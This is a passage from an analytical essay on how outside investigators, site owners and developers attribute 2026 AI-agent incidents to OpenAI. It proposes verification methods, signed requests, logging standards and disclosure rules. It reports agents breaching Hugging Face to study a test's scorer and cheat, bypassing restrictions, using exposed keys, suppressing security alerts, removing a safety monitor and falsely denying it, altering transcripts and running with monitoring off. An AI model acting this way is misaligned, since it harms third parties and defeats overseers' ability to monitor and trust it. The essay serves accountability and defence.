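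How sure someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Let *W* be the cost of acting if the suspicion is wrong, and *M* the cost of failing to act if it is right. If *p* is the probability that the suspicion is right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*W*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

Saving a server log takes almost no effort, while losing the only record of an intrusion could be serious. If the harm from saving a log needlessly (*W*) is 1 and the harm from losing one that was needed (*M*) is 50, both invented figures, it makes sense to save the log when the chance that an agent was involved is above about 2%. For publicly naming a company, the relevant probability is that this particular company was responsible. If a false accusation would do 40 units of harm and silence about a true one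 would do 10, that probability should be above 80%. A wiki owner who sees a 10% chance that some odd edits came from an agent should therefore save the logs before deleting the pages, but has no good reason yet to accuse anyone.

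## How can an attribution be checked, and what have checks found?

Before anyone publicly names a company, it helps to know whether the attribution would hold up if someone else checked it. There are five ways to check, each needing more access than the last. Outsiders can rerun the published analysis or look for the same activity by another route. A site owner can search its own logs. A developer can search its job records or let outside investigators in. The later checks can test claims about the operator, the model and the intent, but they depend on the cooperation of companies that may dislike the findings.

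### Rerunning the analysis

Researchers have released data about the German wiki, the urlquery scans and the US Department of Education requests, so anyone can download it and check counts, dates and statements about what the text contains. But these checks start with the records that the researchers chose, so they repeat any mistakes made in choosing them.

It is more informative to have a second analyst sort a sample of the raw records without seeing how the first one sorted them. Their rate of agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything an agent's work will agree most of the time whatever the truth is. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

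κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts sort the same scans, each attributes 90% of them to agents, and they agree on 90% of the scans (invented figures). By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The analysts could reach a kappa of 1 and still be wrong if they both used the same bad rule.

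People who worked with the released data in September mostly used it to find more activity. Wiedermann-Möller searched for new sites, and Howard-Jones studied one target from the urlquery scans in detail. A volunteer who confirms an old count can expect very little attention compared with one who finds a new site. Confirming counts may therefore be underused, although it takes the least effort of any check and is the only one that needs nobody's permission.

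### Independent discovery

The six sets of findings that Reuters compared on 9 September are a partial example of independent discovery. Three had appeared on social media, and investigators had shared the other three privately with Reuters. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found agents' messages on at least 10. Most investigators listed the same core of wikis, text-storage sites, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Reuters could not verify each claim individually.

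Six matching results would normally be strong support, but many of these investigators started from the same names and strings on the German wiki. People who search for the same phrase tend to find the same pages, so if one of those pages contains the phrase for an innocent reason, all six may list it.

Shared search terms also distort estimates of how much remains to be found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. For websites, the same method gives

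*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m*

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of sites that two groups found, and *m* is the number that both found. If Yoon's 18 sites and Von Arx's 23 had 12 in common (an invented figure), the total would be about 18 × 23 ÷ 12, or roughly 35. The formula assumes that a site in one group's list is no more likely than any other to be in the second group's. When both groups search for the same strings, the overlap is larger than it should be and the estimate is too low. With complete overlap, *m* would be 18 and the estimate would be 23, as if nothing were left to find. Von Arx didn't believe that, and told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

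A search from a different starting point would be a better test. It could show that people had been using one of the supposedly distinctive names for years, which would weaken every link based on that name. The RubyGems case comes closest to this kind of independence. The security companies Mend and Socket described the packages in May without knowing about the German wiki, so the later suspicion of OpenAI could not have influenced what they recorded. Their independent accounts help establish what happened, but they didn't reach the same attribution, so the link to OpenAI still depends on the comparison researchers made in September.

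OpenAI did not directly answer Reuters' question about the number of sites. It said that nothing else matched the attack on Hugging Face, but that could be true however many wikis its agents had used.

### The site owner's logs

Site owners can look for activity that never appeared on a public page. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation reported that an investigation of its own platforms had found agents making millions of automated requests for data and crawling millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. Almost all of the agents' edits were tests in practice areas that general readers don't see.

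The Foundation also checked whether agents had used its sites as another message board. It found no evidence of coordination, although some agents had written notes about their tasks in its public note-taking service. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data either. These negative findings deserve more weight than an outsider's would, because the Foundation can search its traffic records as well as its pages.

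The Foundation is more confident about some claims than others. In the post's introduction, it says it "can confirm" some activity by OpenAI's agents. In the detailed findings, it "believes" that OpenAI was operating the agents behind the edits, the heavy traffic and the attempts to compromise the note-taking service, and it says the agents that took notes were "likely" OpenAI's. It describes a few changes to a citation tool as "potentially malicious".

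The general statement can reasonably be firmer than its parts. Suppose there are four findings, each with an 80% chance of really involving OpenAI's agents (an invented figure). If the four are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.998

or 99.8%. But if the Foundation recognised OpenAI's agents by the same method each time, an error in the method would undermine all four findings together, and the chance would be closer to 80%. The post doesn't explain the method, so readers can't tell which figure is nearer, and nobody outside can rerun the analysis.

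The Foundation found attribution hard even though it has its own security teams and runs sites with up to 15 billion page views a month. The owner of a small site, such as the high-school teacher who set up a chemistry wiki in 2008, is unlikely to do better. Most of the agents' messages have turned up on small sites, where owners are less able to check an attribution.

Owners also have their own interests. Bots account for 65% of the most resource-consuming traffic on Wikimedia's projects, according to 2025 figures, and the post calls on AI companies to help repair the damage their agents do. That gives the Foundation a reason to publicise what it finds. An owner that holds customers' private data may have a reason to keep an intrusion quiet, because customers could lose trust in it.

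### The developer's confirmation

A developer is usually best placed to say who was running an agent, but readers still have to assess each of its claims separately. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" and conceded that it had not publicly disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's but left open whether employees had discovered the wiki on 21 June and stopped the job, as the researchers had inferred.

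OpenAI explained why it treated its two best-known cases differently in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had historically treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer wants, largely as a research question. It handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident because the behaviour had affected other parties' security as well as its own. The company thus decided for itself which cases the public would hear about, and Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that developers will keep considerable room to do so until clearer standards exist.

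TechSpot reports that in the Australian Medicare case, an agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal in June while researching spending on medicines, but the authorities did not hear of it until September. That portal is the only Australian government site with confirmed unauthorised access. On several others, the agents dealt with public information. The case makes Cable and colleagues' attribution of the attempts on a different health-statistics site more plausible but does not confirm it.

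A developer's admission, denial and silence differ greatly in strength as evidence about an attribution. Suppose, using invented figures, that within two months a developer admits 60% of true attributions and 1% of false ones, and denies 10% of true ones and 70% of false ones. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.01 = 60 in favour of the attribution, while a denial has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 1 to 7. The developer is silent about the remaining 30% of true attributions and 29% of false ones, so its silence is almost no evidence either way. The real rates are unknown, but a company rarely gains by confessing to something it didn't do, so admissions are generally the most reliable of the three.

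#### The review and the notifications

OpenAI's search of its 50 petabytes of records uses about 7,000 Nvidia processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot, or over $45 million if it runs for three months. AI systems pick out potential cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the work even if they had the data, and none can measure how many cases the AI filter misses. OpenAI could estimate this by running the filter on activity it has already confirmed and checking how much of it the filter picks out.

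OpenAI is conducting its review month by month, working backward from the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The review should therefore reach activity from June early and the urlquery scans from November 2025 much later. Outsiders can't infer anything from OpenAI's silence about those scans until the review has had time to reach them.

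The review has already found activity that nobody could have found from public traces. By 25 September, OpenAI had identified 53 instances in which agents posted images from its users to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. According to Axios, OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face had also disclosed that agents reached the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service.

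By 26 September, OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations, conceding to each that its own models may have done something to the organisation's site or service. Sending a notice doesn't mean OpenAI accepts that the models broke in or saw private data, since it also sends notices when it can't establish whether information was meant to be public. Nor does it mean OpenAI endorses an outside researcher's account, because the notice may concern different activity on the same site.

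In the statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), OpenAI said that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", an admission about its own controls as well as its models' behaviour.

OpenAI sends notices on a rolling basis, so the lack of one doesn't mean the company denies involvement. On 9 September, four days after OpenAI acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, the site's host, Helmut Leitner, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him. OpenAI may have contacted the wiki's operator instead, but Reuters could not reach the operator.

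#### Attempts to see the records

Politicians and prosecutors have tried to get the underlying documents, with little success so far. US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs in August. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient and said that it had not released the logs. A week later, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reports that it had restricted independent auditing. He also complained that its newest model was harder to audit.

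California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to the state's account in Infobae, OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter about events it had already disclosed and did not include the documents the state wanted. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes a passage from the complaint that also mentions redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling.

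OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the state's allegations. A prosecutor suing a company has reason to describe its cooperation as poor. If the case continues, the state may be able to compel OpenAI to produce records, and someone outside the company could then compare its public confirmations with what it knew.

### Outside investigators inside the developer

The attack on Hugging Face has had the most thorough check. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* reports that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC the intruder's origin was unknown at first and its requests came from various IP addresses. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes days of speculation after the company's disclosure on 16 July.

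The attribution came from OpenAI, whose employees found the agent's trace in their own system logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), which cites Reuters. The two companies were in contact by about 20 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI later said it had disclosed the incident "the very next day". That matches the dates if counted from the contact between the companies, but not from the discovery in the logs.

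OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate what the models had done on OpenAI's network and elsewhere, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. The investigators had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, once to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and once to supply a more complete set of transcripts. They ultimately had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning.

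The extra days improved the findings. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. An outsider with only the messages could easily have made the same mistake and would have had nobody to ask.

#### What the investigators could add

The investigators also refined OpenAI's July attribution of the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title as the report, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

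OpenAI's other claim was that the models were looking for secret information to help them cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but conclude that most of the effort went into finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. They could distinguish the two aims because they had access to the agents' reasoning, whereas an attempt to copy files could serve either purpose.

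In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says its own interpretation also changed, from seeing the incident mainly as a security issue to seeing it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A developer's first statement about intent is therefore worth treating as provisional, even when its statement about whose agents were involved is reliable.

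#### What limited them

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the terms also excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported these limits after the German wiki became public. By then they looked more significant, because almost all the wiki edits had been made before 26 June.

The outside assessors also did not check OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which they had not seen before publication. That report draws partly on their assessment, and both rely on OpenAI's records, so the two should not count as independent confirmations. A stronger check would compare the times and contents of requests in Hugging Face's logs with the corresponding steps in OpenAI's transcripts, because neither company controls both sets of records.

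OpenAI also reviewed the published text and could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is sensible, but readers still have to trust the investigators about material that only they and OpenAI have seen.

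The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this concern affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

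The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents that produced the transcripts had also altered some of them.

OpenAI has since offered wider access. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Inc. Russia identifies the evaluators as Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, and says they will have access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

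Transluce's researchers published much of the outside evidence against OpenAI. By participating, they could compare their attributions with the company's records, if the terms allow it. They would also gain a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as METR has.

### What has become of the attributions

The table lists the main outside attributions of 2026 and what was publicly known about each by mid-November. "Unanswered" means no public confirmation or denial of that specific attribution is known.

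| Attribution | Made public | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: an autonomous agent, with no company named | 16 July | Sure of an agent; origin unknown | Confirmed on 21 July, when OpenAI identified its models |
| German wiki: agents that OpenAI was running | 4 September | "Best guess" | Confirmed on 5 September; the reason the edits stopped is unanswered |
| More than ten other sites, in the findings that Reuters compared | 9 September | Varies by investigator | Unanswered site by site |
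| RubyGems: agents that OpenAI was running | 11 September | Stated as fact | Confirmed; OpenAI calls the tasks benign |
| urlquery scans, including attempts on Australian health statistics | 23 September | "Higher" or "moderate" | Unanswered as a whole; OpenAI has acknowledged other activity on Australian government sites |
| US Department of Education | Late September | Attributed to OpenAI | OpenAI was still investigating on 26 September |
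| Library and Archives Canada | Late September | Not confidently attributed | Unanswered; OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings |
| UNCTADstat scans | After 23 September | "Highly likely" | Partly confirmed: OpenAI found some overlap with known cases |
| 55 websites on Asymmetric Security's list | By 1 October | Sure of OpenAI's agents; unsure what data they obtained | Unanswered as a list |
| Wikimedia's platforms | 5 October | "We believe" and "likely" | Unanswered |

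Three of the ten attributions have been fully confirmed, and none has been denied. Neither the 100% success rate among cases with a full answer nor the 30% rate among all ten measures how accurate the investigators are.

Early replies from a developer can make attributions look more accurate than they are, because confirming an attribution takes less work than denying it. To confirm one, a developer such as OpenAI needs to find a single job that matches the traces. To deny one with confidence, it has to search all the records that could contain a match. Confirmations therefore tend to arrive first. Suppose investigators make 20 attributions, of which 12 are right (invented figures). After two months, the developer has confirmed 6 of the right ones and denied 1 of the wrong ones. Six of the seven answered attributions (86%) are then right, compared with 60% of all 20.

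The ten rows are also not all independent tests. The RubyGems and UNCTAD attributions both rely on similarities to the German wiki agents, so OpenAI's admission about the wiki made both more credible. The claims also differ in difficulty. Hugging Face had to recognise that an agent was in its systems, whereas the researchers studying RubyGems had to name the company running the agents.

The results also depend on which cases the table includes. Investigators tend to publish the cases they find convincing, and most of these investigators were looking for OpenAI's agents. If the table included the suggestion that superintelligence caused November's outages, it would contain a clear failure. To measure accuracy, someone would have to randomly sample all the attributions investigators made, including doubtful ones they never published, and find out whether each was correct.

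## What records and rules would make attribution more direct?

Outside investigators relied on resemblances in 2026 because most of the agents' requests did not reliably identify their sender. After its own investigation, the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify. Developers could do this by publishing address lists, signing requests and giving each agent an identifier. All three methods depend on the developer's cooperation and miss some traffic, so the developer's own records and duty to report also matter.

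### Address lists and signed requests

The simplest measure is for a developer to publish the IP addresses its agents use. OpenAI already does this for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. If its list had also covered the machines it uses for training and testing, anyone could have checked whether the edits to the German wiki came from them. A developer would also have to keep dated copies of old lists, because addresses change hands and a site owner who examines a June log in September needs the list from June.

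A digital signature doesn't depend on the address. The sender signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Backman, Richer and Sporny's *HTTP Message Signatures*, a proposed internet standard, describes how to sign chosen parts of a web request so that the signature can still be checked if an intermediary alters other parts.

The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is adapting this method to automated traffic. Its draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is dated 1 September and may still change.

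Under this scheme, a signed request has extra header fields, which are lines of information that accompany it. One contains the signature, another lists what the signature covers, and a third, Signature-Agent, says where to find the sender's keys. When such a request arrives, the site's server would go through these steps:

1. Read the fields. If there is no signature, the request is simply unidentified.
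2. Check that the signature is meant for this purpose, covers the parts the site requires and has not expired.
3. Fetch the sender's list of public keys. The IETF draft puts this list at a standard location, so the server knows where to look. The request names one key on the list, and the documentation for UCP, a commerce protocol that supports the same scheme, requires that name to be a fingerprint calculated from the key itself.
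4. Rebuild the exact text that the sender signed, using the request as it arrived.
5. Use the public key to check the signature against that text.
6. Accept, slow down or refuse the request. OpenLink Software's *HTTP Message Signatures* recommends refusing a request whose signature fails.

An owner who may need the evidence later should also save the signed parts of the request, the signature, and a copy of the public key, because the developer may replace its keys.

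A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request. The owner still has to check who controls the domain that published the key, since a hoaxer could register a domain with "openai" in its name and sign every request correctly. Someone who stole the real key could also pass all six steps, which is a realistic risk because agents have found and used other people's exposed keys.

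A signature also needs to cover the right parts of a request. The example in sysdesign-wiki's *HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421)* covers the website's name and the Signature-Agent field, but not the page requested. Until the signature expired, someone who captured that request could attach its signature to a request for a different page on the same site. Docs.rs' *actpub-httpsig 0.2.3*, code for checking signatures, guards against this by rejecting any signature that leaves out a part the site requires, such as the full address or a fingerprint of the content. If the signature on a wiki edit covered the content, an outsider could confirm what text the sender had signed. An ordinary server log can't provide that confirmation, because the site's owner could have changed the log.

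### Identifying a single agent

A signature may identify only the company whose key it uses, and thousands of agents could share that key. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a "Signature Agent Card" that states a service's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The owner of a little-used wiki could compare the declared rate with the rate they observe, but still couldn't tell one agent from another.

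To make attribution more direct, each request needs an identifier for the agent's run. Sigilum, a system for authenticating AI agents, includes the agent's own key among the signed parts of each request. If the German wiki's visitors had used identifiers like this, investigators could have counted agents directly instead of working from 3,700 names.

A permanent identifier could harm users' privacy, however, because websites could compare records and follow one person's agent from site to site. A developer could avoid this by calculating a different identifier for each site:

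identifier = *H*(secret key, run number, site's domain)

Here *H* is a keyed hash, a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody without the key can recover the inputs from the result. The wiki's owner could group all of one run's edits, and the developer could look up the run. Two site owners couldn't discover by themselves that the same run had visited both sites. The drawback is that outside investigators couldn't either, so links such as the one between the UNCTAD scans and the German wiki would still need other evidence or the developer's help.

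An identifier scheme also works only if operators register. AI Investigations, an open collection of resources for investigating AI incidents, describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its proposed change to the Matplotlib code library was rejected. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, and nobody has reliably identified who deployed it. An identifier scheme would have helped only if the deployer had chosen to use it or the code-sharing platform had required it.

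### Traffic that signatures miss

The main limit of signatures is that they identify only cooperative traffic. When an agent reaches a site through a relay service, the relay makes a new request without the agent's signature, if it had one. If Arquivo.pt had signed its requests on 17 June, the US Department of Education could have confirmed that they came from a Portuguese web archive, but that was already apparent from the addresses.

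Signing direct requests requires the developer's cooperation, but not the agent's. A developer can send all its agents' traffic through a gateway, a machine that signs every outgoing request, so that an agent can't simply leave the signature off. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the developer must set up the agents' machines to let the gateway read the requests. An agent that finds a way around the gateway would still send unsigned requests.

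A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that a developer was not involved. For illustration, suppose the developer's agents leave 1% of their ordinary requests unsigned, but 80% of the requests they send while bypassing a restriction. Suppose also that 90% of suspicious requests from other sources are unsigned. The likelihood ratio for the developer's involvement, given an unsigned suspicious request, is then 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.9, which barely changes the odds. An analyst who used the 1% figure would get about 0.01 and wrongly clear the developer.

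### What a developer would have to keep

The developer's logs can cover traffic that arrives unsigned at its target. To answer a question from outside, they need at least the following:

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Time, in UTC | Different jobs may use the same address minutes apart |
| Destination | The full address shows a relay's real target if the agent put it there |
| Outgoing address | The site owner can compare it with the server log |
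| Run | It leads to the transcript and to other requests from the same job |
| Model version | Early and late versions may behave differently |
| Operator | It separates the developer's own jobs from those of customers and testers |

The recorded destination has to include any web address embedded in the request. Someone searching OpenAI's logs only for visits to the Department of Education's domain would miss 200,000 requests if the logs recorded them as visits to Arquivo.pt.

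The gateway should write these records, because an agent may be able to change anything on its own machine. AI Investigations warns investigators to check whether an agent could edit its own record, and cites an agent that deleted a live database in 2025 and then fabricated records. It also notes that stopping an agent can destroy evidence, and recommends withdrawing the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort. No standard yet exists for preserving an agent's session.

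The cases of 2026 suggest keeping request records for at least a year. Researchers attributed the RubyGems packages to OpenAI 129 days after the first one appeared. OpenAI can also be slow to notice what its own models have done. In October 2025, according to The Indian Express, one of them uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service so it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says the company discovered what seems to be the same case on 25 May 2026. A 90-day log of the upload would have expired by then.

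A year's request records need not take much space. Suppose agents made a billion requests a day and each record took 500 bytes. A year's records would total about 180 terabytes, less than 0.4% of the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching. Transcripts take far more space, so a developer might keep them for less time but preserve a run's transcripts as soon as someone asks about that run.

### A query that reveals little

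Site owners may not want to hand a developer their visitors' data, and developers have customers' data and unreleased models to protect. No standard query exists, but the following design would limit what each side learns:

1. The owner proves control of the site, for example by posting a code that the developer supplies. This stops competitors from asking about other people's sites.
2. For each suspicious request, the owner sends the time to the nearest minute, the visitor's address and a hash of the page requested. The owner leaves out names, cookies and message contents.
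3. The developer calculates the same hashes for its own requests to that site, including those it can trace through relays, and compares them. For relayed requests it ignores the visitor's address.
4. The developer answers "match", "no match in complete records" or "cannot tell". For a match, it adds whether the operator was the developer itself, a customer or an outside tester, without naming a customer or revealing the task.
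5. The developer gives the case a number and saves the matching records, so that a court or an agreed auditor can check the answer later.

The third answer matters because "no match" means very little if the developer has deleted half its logs.

Hashing a page's address doesn't always hide it. If the address ends in a six-digit order number, a computer can hash all million possibilities almost instantly and find the match. Sites with addresses like this could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries they have in common without revealing the rest.

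The owner can also test the developer's honesty and the quality of its records. Before sending the list of suspicious requests, the owner could ask ChatGPT to open a few pages, then add the resulting requests and some invented ones to the list. A developer that misses the real visits or reports matches for the invented ones has a problem with its records or its search. A dishonest developer might still recognise its public product's traffic and answer truthfully only about that, so an auditor would need to check some of the other answers.

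### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published the framework it had promised after the German wiki case, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It is voluntary. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable.

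The third track matters most to site owners because it includes cases that may require notifying someone outside the company. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases that outsiders most need to hear about quickly are therefore the most likely to have no deadline.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, all about unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). In at least three, agents used outside services without permission, either by uploading files or by using someone's exposed key. Based on the discovery dates in Financial Express, OpenAI disclosed the exposed-key case 114 days after its discovery and the most recent of the six after 38 days. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more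 rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's concession that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

OpenAI published its 20 October report much faster. The two incidents it covers happened on 3 and 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, so the report came 12 and 10 weekdays later, within OpenAI's target for minor investigations. In the first, an agent that had been told not to send workplace messages also suppressed alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent removed a safety monitor while copying code and then wrongly denied it. The report appeared on OpenAI's alignment research blog, and neither case involved an intrusion into anyone else's website, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The report therefore shows how fast OpenAI can publish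 an internal case, which is easier than publishing one that involves a third party.

The incidents also show why a developer's logs may have gaps. CNA reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. If a run like that reached an outside website, the developer might have no record of it unless a separate system had logged the traffic.

### Duties in the EU and the United States

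OpenAI has signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. The time allowed for a first report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | Time allowed |
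|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Hugging Face fits the second row. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit any category cleanly. Anyone could edit the German wiki, so ordinary posts didn't breach its security, although the attempts to plant hostile code come closer to a breach. The OECD's incident monitor counted the effect on the site as property damage, but the code requires *serious* harm, and text that a moderator can delete probably isn't serious enough.

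Even if the posts had qualified, the wiki's host might not have heard about them, because reports under the code go to regulators. The reporting deadline also starts only when developers learn of an incident, which gives them little reason to look for one.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. In July, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that the EU had moved its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. AI Investigations lists 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but it last reviewed its list in June. A general research agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case.

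No known US federal law specifically requires developers to report unauthorised activity by their agents, though breach-notification rules may apply if an agent obtains personal data. In September OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting such incidents to the government, according to The Indian Express, and President Trump has urged the industry to police itself.

California has a narrower duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to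 subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Posts on a wiki don't meet this definition. The agent that removed its monitor on 6 October comes closer, but one false denial during a coding task may not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### When should a site owner be told?

The best argument for telling system owners promptly is that their evidence expires. A server log that is kept for 60 days can show what an agent received, independently of the developer's account, but only if the owner knows to save it. Even if the developer preserves its own records, outsiders would have nothing to check them against once the owner's log is gone.

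Owners who hear early can also limit the damage by closing a security gap or replacing an exposed password. A short notice takes little effort, and the owner can judge better than the developer what was private. Developers can object that many visits cause no damage and that a small site may have nobody able to act on a warning, but these two reasons for sending a notice still apply in those cases.

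Early findings may be wrong, which is one reason to delay notifying a system's owner. OpenAI's understanding of what its agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, for example, changed over several weeks. But an owner can save logs without knowing why an agent acted. A first notice could give the times, addresses and pages involved, grade each claim separately, and leave the rest undetermined. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument, since its framework allows it to publish a report before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

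Security is a stronger reason to delay public disclosure, because attackers could learn from a detailed report about a weakness that the owner hasn't yet repaired. But security is a poor reason to keep the information from the owner, who usually has to make the repair. If a flaw affects many sites, the developer can tell the owners and the software's maintainers first and publish later.

The problem of false alarms is harder to dismiss. Suppose a needless private notice does 1 unit of harm and failing to send a needed one does 20 (invented figures). Under the rule for acting on a suspicion, which compares these harms, sending a notice is justified whenever the chance that it is right exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. But if most notices were near that threshold, about 19 in 20 would be wrong, and owners would soon ignore them. Each false alarm would then do more harm, so the sensible threshold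 would be higher. A developer could save its own records at 5%, ask a person to review the case by a set deadline to avoid indefinite delay, and notify the owner when the evidence is better.
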